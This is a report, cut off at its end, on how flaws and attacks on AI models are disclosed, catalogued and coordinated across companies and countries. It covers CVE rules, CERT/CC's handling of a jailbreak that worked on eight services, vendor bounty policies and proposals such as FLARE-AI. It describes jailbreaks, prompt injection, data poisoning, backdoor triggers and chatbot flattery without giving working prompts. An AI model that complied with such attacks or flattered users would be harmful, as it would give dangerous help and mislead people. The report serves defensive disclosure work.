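# Coordinated disclosure and shared catalogues of attacks on AI models across jurisdictions

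## How software flaws are disclosed and how flaws in AI models differ

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. A flaw here means any condition or behaviour of a system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. Security researchers and software companies developed the practice over more than thirty years for bugs in code. People now also find ways to attack AI models, but nobody has settled whom the finder should tell, when the finding may become public or where it should be recorded, and the answers differ between companies and countries.

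The problem is clearest when one attack works on several companies' models. In early 2025 David Kuzsmar reported such an attack to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports with US government sponsorship. The attack was a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. Nearly the same wording worked on eight services from American, Chinese and French companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral, and gave access to instructions on weapons, drugs, phishing and malware.

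According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the centre notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five had seven weeks before publication, and X had seventeen days. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to stop the attack, but the note includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuzsmar's attack and the other six developers as "Unknown", so those six developers' customers could not learn from it whether the attack still worked.

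Kuzsmar had a coordinator, a third party that takes in reports, informs every affected developer and arranges publication. Finders who go directly to the companies face policies that differ from one to the next. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both test models professionally, so their account reflects the finder's perspective.

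### The process for software

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process of disclosing software flaws into phases, adapted from an international standard. A finder discovers a weakness. A reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, whoever makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the other reports in the queue, a step called triage. Then the vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.

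During that time the parties observe an embargo, an agreed period in which they keep the flaw from the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that embargoes usually last a few months, and that under the older norms a reporter could still tell other affected parties privately. When the fix is ready, the vendor, the reporter or the coordinator publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and what to do about it, usually with an identifier that everyone can cite. The deployers, the organisations that run the product, then install the fix.

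CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts and the more parties it includes, and that if one person can find a weakness, somebody else can too. Evidence that attackers are already using a weakness is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

CERT/CC, one of several institutions that support this process, has coordinated disclosure since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Reporters turn to it when a flaw affects many vendors, when a vendor does not answer, or when they are in dispute with a vendor. Because CERT/CC deals with all the vendors together, no single vendor can hide a finding indefinitely.

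The identifiers come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a programme that dates from 1999. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains it with backing from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a CVE identifier lets different parties discuss a vulnerability and be confident that they mean the same one. The organisations that may assign identifiers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), and each has its own scope. The Apache Software Foundation, for instance, takes reports about its own open-source projects, and a reporter who disagrees with its decision can appeal to MITRE. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts 510 CNAs from 42 countries. Since November 2025 ENISA has also been a "root" in the programme, which means it recruits, trains and supports CNAs in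 Europe.

Defenders learn little from an identifier alone. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database adds a standard name for the affected product, a category for the underlying weakness, and a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A hospital's IT department can use these to check whether it runs the affected product and decide whether the patch can wait.

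A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws under rules that specify which products and kinds of flaw qualify and sometimes forbid the finder to publish. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. Neither reliably covers attacks on AI models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that attacks on the models themselves were less consistently in scope. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, a person who probes a model for dangerous answers is usually breaking the developer's terms of use. It is therefore unclear whether a safe harbour written for software security applies.

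### Attacks, flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Besides jailbreaks, three kinds of attack on models recur in the literature. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user or operator. Data poisoning tampers with the examples or labels from which a model learns, so the model is compromised before anyone uses it. Training data extraction gets a model to reveal the data it learned from. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) mention a case in which one string of text led a language model to repeat sensitive training data. Researchers use "adversarial input" for anything given to a model to make it fail, including jailbreaks and prompt injections.

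Whether such an attack exposes a "vulnerability" depends on whose definition applies. CERT/CC defines the term broadly, as a condition or behaviour that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The CVE definition that Cattell and colleagues quote is narrower and requires a weakness that, when exploited, harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's AI malware detector, CERT/CC issued a note about it, but the finding never received a CVE identifier.

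*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, explains how four related terms are used. "Flaw" is the broadest. An "incident" is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. The following chapters use "vulnerability" more narrowly, to mean a weakness that an attacker can use to break the security of a product.

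A medical chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose has a flaw and poses a hazard, even if no attacker is involved. If a stranger can make the same chatbot reveal another patient's records, it also has a vulnerability. An incident occurs when a patient takes the wrong dose or the records get out. These labels matter because disclosure channels use them to decide which reports to accept. A programme that accepts only vulnerabilities can reject a report of the dosing error, and often rejects jailbreaks too.

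### Why models fit the process badly

People who triage software reports assume that a bug is either there or not. Model behaviour is probabilistic, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that users expect them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may change little, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Somebody has to choose the point at which errors count as a flaw. FAR.AI, the testing non-profit that Gleave leads, uses the term "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and sets the threshold at success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. That threshold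 is reasonable, but another tester could choose a different one and reach a different count.

Fixing a flaw in an AI model is also a matter of degree. A patch can remove a coding error outright, but retraining a model or adding a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous) only makes an attack rarer or more expensive. FAR.AI therefore expresses robustness as the cost of finding a working attack. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it reported that finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those two above $14,200. The search drew on publicly documented techniques, so the $14,200 minimum applies only to that method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a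 universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

An embargo normally ends when the fix is ready, so embargoes are harder to set when nobody can say what counts as ready. Bieringer and colleagues consider it an open question how responsible disclosure should work for attacks that a developer may be unable to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, and say that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Fixes are also hard to check because companies run most consumer models on their own servers and change them without showing users a version number, as Cattell and colleagues note. After a repair, an outsider can no longer reproduce the original problem or compare the two versions.

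A single model is also used in many products. The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter is, since local law may matter. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other firms' products. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre's group surveyed ask only for the model's name. Companies also adapt models to new purposes, as some have done with Meta's Llama for medicine, and the purpose affects how serious an attack is. Bieringer and colleagues describe an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green, which is a grave security problem in a self-driving car but hardly matters at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. A severity score based on the model alone would not reflect this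 difference. It is often unclear, too, whether the model's developer or the company that built the product should act.

Many attacks on AI models are transferable, meaning that they work on several models. Researchers in Italy got one approach to work on 31 AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, which attributes such results to the leading companies' use of the same basic techniques to build their safeguards. A flawed library shared by hundreds of programs is a rough equivalent in software, but it usually has a maintainer who can repair it once for everybody. Developers whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak have no common part to repair, so each must change its own system. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to contact every company separately. If one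 company repairs its model and the others never hear of the attack, an attacker can switch to one of the other models.

Developers of open-weight models cannot complete the last step of the process, deployment. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, and its developer can neither recall nor update the copies already released. Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use, but the person running an unpatched copy is usually the one at risk and has a reason to update. With a jailbreak, the person running the copy may be the attacker, who would rather keep the old version. An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model can delay misuse and give other developers time to prepare, but it cannot ensure that every copy is repaired before it ends.

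Four views on how to handle flaws in AI models follow. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE should cover the software around a model but not the model's behaviour. A second view is that flaws of every kind should go to an independent coordinator. Some developers prefer to share attacks privately among themselves, and a fourth view is that governments should be told first. Supporters of these views disagree about whether a developer can fix a model before an attack becomes public, how to judge severity, whether a shared list of attacks stays useful for long, and whether findings can lawfully be shared across borders.

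## The case for recording software flaws but not model behaviour

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for running AI, argues that proposals to give an AI model a CVE identifier usually describe something other than a vulnerability in the model. The problem may be a bug in the software around the model, tampering with the files or data that went into it, or a statistical property that all such models share. NVIDIA would generally give identifiers only to the bugs. It would deal with tampering by checking where files come from, and leave application designers to work around the statistical properties.

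### NVIDIA's argument

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a software framework loads and runs it. An application adds log-ins, data storage and rules about who may ask for what. NVIDIA reads CVE policy as requiring, for a CVE entry, a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that outsiders can read data they should not see, change it, or stop the product from working. NVIDIA locates such weaknesses in frameworks and applications, where a programmer can correct the faulty code.

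NVIDIA compares attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker uses an insecure web application to extract secrets from the database behind it. The database runs every query as designed, so the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. In NVIDIA's view, when a model gives a dangerous answer, the fault likewise lies with the application that uses the model.

Before anyone assigns a CVE identifier to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. It would also ask whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. In its view, if an attacker copies a model by querying it many times, the service should have limited the queries. If malicious code runs when someone opens a model file,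 the framework used an unsafe file format, and the identifier belongs to the framework. If an adversarial input makes a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the application should have caught the input.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger by poisoning the training data, because defenders can name the affected file and withdraw it. Even here, NVIDIA would often prefer supply-chain checks to a CVE identifier. The CVE Program's rules also allow, but do not require, CNAs to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

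### A server bug and a jailbreak

Suppose a company runs a customer chatbot on an open-weight model, and a researcher finds a bug in the library that serves the model. The bug lets a stranger run code on the company's server, and so read customers' chats, alter the answers or shut the service down. The library has version numbers, its maintainer can release a corrected version, and everyone running an old version needs to know about the bug, whichever model they serve. CVE was built for this kind of problem, and such bugs do receive identifiers. *No CVE, no problem*, Keller's post for the security company Zafran, gives the example of bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which received standard CVE entries and patches.

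Now suppose a customer uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon from the same chatbot. Nobody has broken into the server or read another customer's chats, and the service is still running. The company may have no corrected version of the model to install, and switching to another model may not help if the jailbreak works on that one too. In NVIDIA's view, the company would learn from an identifier only that people can jailbreak chatbots, which it already knew.

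NVIDIA's argument that an identifier would not help is more convincing than its argument that the model has not failed. NVIDIA reasons that a jailbroken model applies its parameters as trained. But a faulty program also carries out its instructions as written, and people call it faulty because its developer intended something else. Developers likewise intend their models to refuse certain requests, and train them to do so. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability is also wider than NVIDIA's summary of it. Besides harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, it includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It is debatable whether a developer's ban on helping with weapons is a security policy or only a content policy.

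Version 4.0 of the CVE rules, which took effect in August 2024, has provisions that support both sides. It forbids a CNA to decide whether to assign an identifier solely because a product uses AI. It recommends assigning one whether or not a fix exists, which is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement that CVEs track fixable weaknesses. Under the rules, a CNA that still cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier so that people can at least discuss the issue.

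However, the same rules advise CNAs not to count a way around a detector as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. This is consistent with the Cylance case, in which the bypass of the malware detector never received an identifier. A classifier that screens requests for dangerous content is also a detector, so the rule would probably exclude most jailbreaks. The exception might apply to a developer that publicly promised to block one narrow kind of request. Version 4.2.0 of the rules, which the CVE Program moved to on 25 August 2026, keeps separate chapters on identifying vulnerabilities and assigning identifiers.

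NVIDIA's position is harder to defend for training data extraction than for jailbreaks. Suppose an open-weight model has memorised patients' records and anyone who downloads it can recover them. The leak breaks confidentiality, only that model contains the records, and hospitals could use an identifier to see which version to stop using. NVIDIA wants operators to monitor queries or use differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about any one record. But a person who has downloaded the weights need not monitor anything, and developers usually apply differential privacy during training. The developer would have to replace the model, much as it would fix a software bug by releasing a new version of the program.

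### Where the CVE programme draws the line

By October 2025, the programme's AI working group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. According to that month's minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the playbook covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group told the board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position.

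The group's early approach to prompt injection was to look at the consequences. Keller reports that it distinguished cases that merely get past a detector, which would generally not qualify, from cases that produce a familiar security problem, such as the exposure of personal data. However, Keller also mentions seven prompt injection issues in ChatGPT that might have exposed personal data but received no identifier.

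A prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software code, has a catalogue entry. The entry, as shown by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists affected versions from 16.0 onwards and three corrected releases: 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A company that runs GitLab can compare its version with the list and install an update. The entry also places the flaw in a standard category for software that fails to make input safe before including it in a prompt. According to the guidance for that category, which CIRCL reproduces, jailbreaking may have a different root cause.

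### How an AI product gets an identifier

OpenAI is itself a CNA. Under its assignment policy of 20 November 2025, it aims to acknowledge an outside researcher's report within three business days (OpenAI, 2025). The security team then checks whether the problem is real and how severe it is. Once the team has confirmed the problem and begun work on a solution, OpenAI will often reserve an identifier and give it to the researcher, but it keeps the entry private and asks the researcher not to publish yet. When OpenAI has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, the two sides agree on a timetable, and OpenAI publishes the entry in the CVE list and on its own disclosure page.

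The policy covers technical weaknesses that could compromise OpenAI's systems, data or the software it distributes. It excludes hallucinations, jailbreaks and other ways around the model's content rules, and directs people who report these to separate safety channels. OpenAI also generally will not reserve a CVE identifier for a problem on its own servers, so even an ordinary software bug in the hosted version of ChatGPT may never appear in the CVE list. OpenAI gives no reason, but users do not need to install anything when a company repairs its own servers. The CVE Program does accept such problems, and has a tag for entries about products that exist only as hosted services.

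OpenAI's refusal to assign a CVE identifier need not be final. Under version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the best claim to a product, usually its maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the issue is already public and the maker has announced in advance that it will not assign one, a supervising root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours. A researcher who had published a jailbreak could try this route, although the root could still reject the request on the grounds that the jailbreak is a way around a detector.

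### Bugs that AI finds in other products

CVE officials have asked AI companies to play a larger part in the programme, but the request is mainly about bugs that AI models find in ordinary software. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA branch that manages vulnerability disclosure for CVE, told a conference on 14 April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) linked her remarks to the programme's drive to recruit more CNAs. Johannes Clos of ENISA told the magazine he would welcome AI companies as CNAs and named Anthropic as a candidate. A few days before the conference, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing.

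The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* has the same purpose. It would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their AI systems discover, for an initial six months. People must validate the findings, and the companies must provide reproducible evidence. An AI company may not assign an identifier if the maker of the affected product is a CNA. Otherwise, it must contact the maker, and may assign and publish the identifier after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. The existing CVE rules still apply, so the pilot does not make jailbreaks of the companies' own models eligible for CVE identifiers.

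The flood of AI-found bugs strengthens one part of NVIDIA's case, its warning that entries about model behaviour would add noise. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the CVE Program published 48,171 entries in 2025, and that the analyst Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 for 2026. At a forum on 30 July, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries had registered, participants complained of duplicate reports, false positives and unsustainable workloads (CVE Program, 2026). Jailbreaks could multiply entries quickly, because the programme's rules recommend separate identifiers for products that do not share vulnerable code. The attack that David Kuzsmar reported in 2025 worked on eight services, so it might have needed eight identifiers.

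Gamblin himself told the forum that CVE exists to give problems names, and that a longer list does not in itself mean defenders can no longer cope. The number of extra entries is therefore a weaker argument against including jailbreaks than the doubt about whether anyone could act on them.

### What the CVE list already contains

Attacks on AI appear in the CVE list, but rarely. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) examined about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. He built a system of AI agents in which one part proposed a classification and another criticised it. The system sorted the entries into three groups: unrelated to AI, ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. It then matched the adversarial entries to attack types listed by NIST, the US standards agency.

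About 1.57% of the entries, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Ordinary supply-chain vulnerabilities made up 1.05% of all entries, and adversarial attacks 0.52%, or under 700. Maugeri found that more adversarial attacks were disclosed from 2024 onwards, but that several of NIST's attack types were under-represented.

NVIDIA would expect the two-to-one ratio if most real vulnerabilities were in the surrounding software. The same ratio could also arise if CNAs rejected reports about models, since rejected reports leave no entry to count. Maugeri recommends adding the full text of advisories and other outside sources in future work, because short CVE descriptions often omit the detail needed to classify an attack.

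### What vendors accept and exclude

Vendors' own policies show more clearly what they turn away. For the study *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's AI product lists. They searched vendors' websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines. They found 168 policies and analysed in detail the 48 that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They also used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

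Of the vendors, 36% had no apparent way to report a vulnerability, 40% ran bug bounties, and the rest offered unpaid programmes or just a contact address. The table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of report.

| Kind of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorisation | 8 | 0 |
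| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks. Still, vendors were most willing to accept reports that described a breach of ordinary security, whatever technique the attacker had used. Piao, Li and Woods explain that a vendor might think this sufficient because it should fix the cause of a customer data leak whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. They also point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar in an abusive letter. On this view, AI is new in that people expect the product to prevent harmful uses, which a process for security bugs was never meant to do.

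The most common reasons for exclusion were that a report showed too little impact, given by eight vendors, and that the model was behaving as expected, given by seven. Five vendors mentioned problems that nobody could reproduce reliably. Only two said that a patch was impossible, although this is central to NVIDIA's argument.

In August 2025, Google was telling researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be infeasible. It sent reports of abuse risks to a separate reward programme because, it said, such risks are often inherent in a product's features. In 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still counted Google DeepMind among the developers that exclude jailbreaks. Amazon likewise described some content problems as matters of responsible use with no clear effect on an application's security.

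OpenAI has changed its bounty policy since the study. In 2025 its public channel for reports about model behaviour paid nothing, although it also ran private bounty campaigns on biological risks. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some problems even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections that take over a victim's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time, and agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. It also covers leaks of proprietary information and ways around account suspensions. The 50% threshold gives triage staff a usable test for behaviour that varies between attempts.

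OpenAI's public bounty programme still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are making a model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. It says it runs private campaigns for certain serious harms. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its campaign on biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI evidently considers some jailbreaks serious enough to pay for, but it handles them outside both its public bounty and the CVE list.

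### Flaws without an owner

If CVE covers only software, a real flaw in a model may end up with no owner and no public record. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) make this objection most fully in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, and especially in an earlier version of that paper, *Mind the Gap*. NVIDIA's rule depends on someone being able to identify the component at fault. In ordinary software, an investigator can often trace a vulnerability to a particular program or library. But bad behaviour in an AI system may come from polluted training data, from weights taken from another company, or from the code, and it may be impossible to prove which.

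This uncertainty makes it easy for each party to pass a report on. Bieringer and colleagues cite research showing that teams tend to treat security as somebody else's responsibility, and with AI it is also unclear whether the security team or the AI team should act. The same happens between companies. If a travel company builds a chatbot on another developer's model and a researcher finds that it gives dangerous advice, the travel company cannot retrain the model, and the developer may classify the report as a content problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 48% of model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. It recommends that application companies either forward such reports or tell researchers whose model they use.

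*Mind the Gap* agrees with NVIDIA that almost all models are open to known kinds of attack and that listing those weaknesses again would teach defenders little, so it does not ask for a CVE identifier for every jailbreak. It proposes recording which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, along with the exact model and version, its intended use and its safeguards. An independent body would receive the reports and could check an attack on a substitute model, so companies would not have to reveal their own. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has since chosen the group's reporting scheme as the basis for a standard.

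Supporters of the narrow rule can accept most of this. Even if CVE leaves out a jailbreak, a developer can still run a safety channel, and another database can still record the case. Supporters can also argue that the builder of an application is often best placed to act. The travel company cannot retrain the model, but it can restrict what the chatbot may read and do, and filter its answers. If the failure exposes customers' data, the application can get a CVE entry, as GitLab did.

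That answer is less satisfactory when one company both trains the model and runs the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. NVIDIA would assign any identifier to the application, but OpenAI generally does not assign identifiers for problems on its servers, and its best-paid route for reporting jailbreaks requires secrecy. A school that relies on ChatGPT could not learn from the CVE list that a jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT, or whether OpenAI had since stopped the attack.

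## The case for reporting all flaws to an independent coordinator

If CVE covers only software, the developer of a model usually decides alone whether a reported behaviour counts as a flaw. Supporters of an independent coordinator want an outsider to share that decision and one report to reach every company with an affected model. They want the coordinator to accept reports of every kind of flaw, including those that involve no attacker, and sort them afterwards.

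### From vulnerabilities to flaws

The idea goes back to a 2024 framework by Cattell and colleagues, which defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "intent and scope" of a model's design. A developer would set these out in an extended model card, a public document that describes what a model is for and how well it should work. For instance, the maker of a malware detector might promise that it will flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand and miss no more than one malicious file in ten. A single missed file would be an expected error, but a customer who found that the detector missed half of all malicious files could report a flaw. The card would also list known problems that the developer could not or would not fix within a year, and nobody could report those.

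A reporter would submit sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer would check that the samples supported the claim, then decide whether the behaviour violated the card. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. The appeal matters most when only the developer can see the evidence. If the developer replied that the reporter happened to pick bad examples and that its own records showed a normal error rate, it could show those records to the panel in confidence. The panel could then uphold or overrule the rejection.

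The proposal's weak point is that developers write their own model cards, so a developer that promises little leaves little to report. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for a Mistral model that other companies were meant to build on. They propose a "common use" clause, which would require the card to cover any purpose that enough people used the model for, whatever the developer had first intended. They do not say how many people would be enough. The definition of a flaw that FLARE-AI later adopted goes further, because it includes violations of an implicit policy, even if the developer never wrote that policy down.

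### The trial at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the framework at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with the WildGuard classifier. The organisers deliberately wrote a model card that no model could satisfy. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

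The reviewers had more trouble than the hackers. McGregor and colleagues liken each review to a small peer review, because a report had to demonstrate a pattern and not just one bad answer. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they gave a single example of a well-known failure. To keep people interested, the reviewers began paying $50 for a good single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. So many jailbreaks came in for the smaller prize that the reviewers stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, annoyed at first by the demand for more evidence, learned to supply it and earned $2,350.

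While processing the reports, the reviewers discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they intended, which made the combined system easier to jailbreak. The participants could not see how the two were connected, and users of commercial products often cannot see this either. McGregor and colleagues concluded that a card should describe the whole system, not only the model.

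The reviewers also had to decide what counted as harmful. Some material, such as certain images of religious figures, is illegal or taboo in one culture but legal or even celebrated in another. A coordinator that took reports from many countries would face this problem constantly.

The reviewers came from the Allen Institute and its partner in the safety programme, UL Research Institutes, so the trial tested the standard of evidence better than it tested independent judging. Cattell and colleagues had expected developers and reporters to settle the vast majority of cases between themselves, so an independent panel would have little work. They may be right, but the developer's staff would still have to read every report first.

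### Three proposals for the industry

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into three proposals: standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and shared infrastructure for distributing reports. Its 34 authors include academics, lawyers, and people from Google, Microsoft and two bug bounty platforms.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel outline a standard report that would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. For bad outputs, the report would also state how often they appear in response to relevant prompts, so that a developer could tell a jailbreak that works nine times in ten from one that worked once.

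Each developer would run a disclosure programme that covered safety as well as security, accepted anonymous reports and let reporters track what happened to their reports. Many companies offer only an email address, which does not meet these requirements. The developer would also promise not to take legal action against researchers unless it had evidence that they broke its rules for testing. Without such a promise, researchers may hesitate to test a model, because many terms of use forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection.

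The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to government agencies and to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data suppliers, developers, hosting services and companies that build applications. It would inform the public after a delay, and for sensitive flaws it would set the length of that delay and consider requests to extend it. In the earlier example of a travel company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, the centre would notify both the company and the developer of the underlying model, so neither could assume that the other was handling it.

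In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complained that reports either disappear into a developer's inbox or turn into public shaming on social media, and that neither ensures a fix. Appel said the group was discussing a pilot of the centre with partners.

British agencies have supported part of this approach. In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far disclosure methods from cyber security could help with AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the agencies started from the NCSC's existing guidance on software vulnerabilities and drew on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They suggested principles for programmes that pay people for finding ways around safeguards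 and for those that only receive reports of them.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies advised developers to define a programme's scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers. They warned that sorting the reports could be expensive and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. Their advice covered programmes run by individual developers and left open how companies might cooperate on attacks that transfer from one model to another, which is the problem the proposed centre is meant to solve.

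### What FLARE-AI's designers found

FLARE-AI, which many of the same people released in July 2026, is a reporting form with a routing system rather than a staffed centre. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Some belong to developers and accept reports only about those developers' products. Others, including the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, accept reports about any AI system. The AI Incident Database collects harms reported in the news, and MITRE ATLAS focuses on attacks.

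Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Nine have a way to make a report public, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although the people who receive reports said they need to know this to decide what to handle first. The table compares FLARE-AI with six of the systems.

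| Form | Total fields | Required fields | Systems covered | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security bugs) | 7 | 4 | OpenAI's own | No |
| Anthropic | 9–20 | 5 | Anthropic's own | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | 7 | Any | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | 13 | Any | Yes |
| CISA | 28–45 | 18–20 | Any | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 53 | 15 | Any | No |
| FLARE-AI | 17–30 | 6 | Any | Yes |

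Between June and August 2025, Longpre's group also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. They wanted a short form, because a long one would discourage people from reporting, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires little information and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

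Academics pointed out that a flaw such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter users may do little harm to one person but a great deal across a society, so the form has separate questions about individual and societal harm. It also has a question about the reporter's country, partly to help developers meet their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Most of the organisations were North American or European, and none of the seven developers was Chinese. This is a serious gap for a system meant to send reports to every affected company, because the attack that David Kuzsmar reported in 2025 also worked on DeepSeek.

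### One report from start to finish

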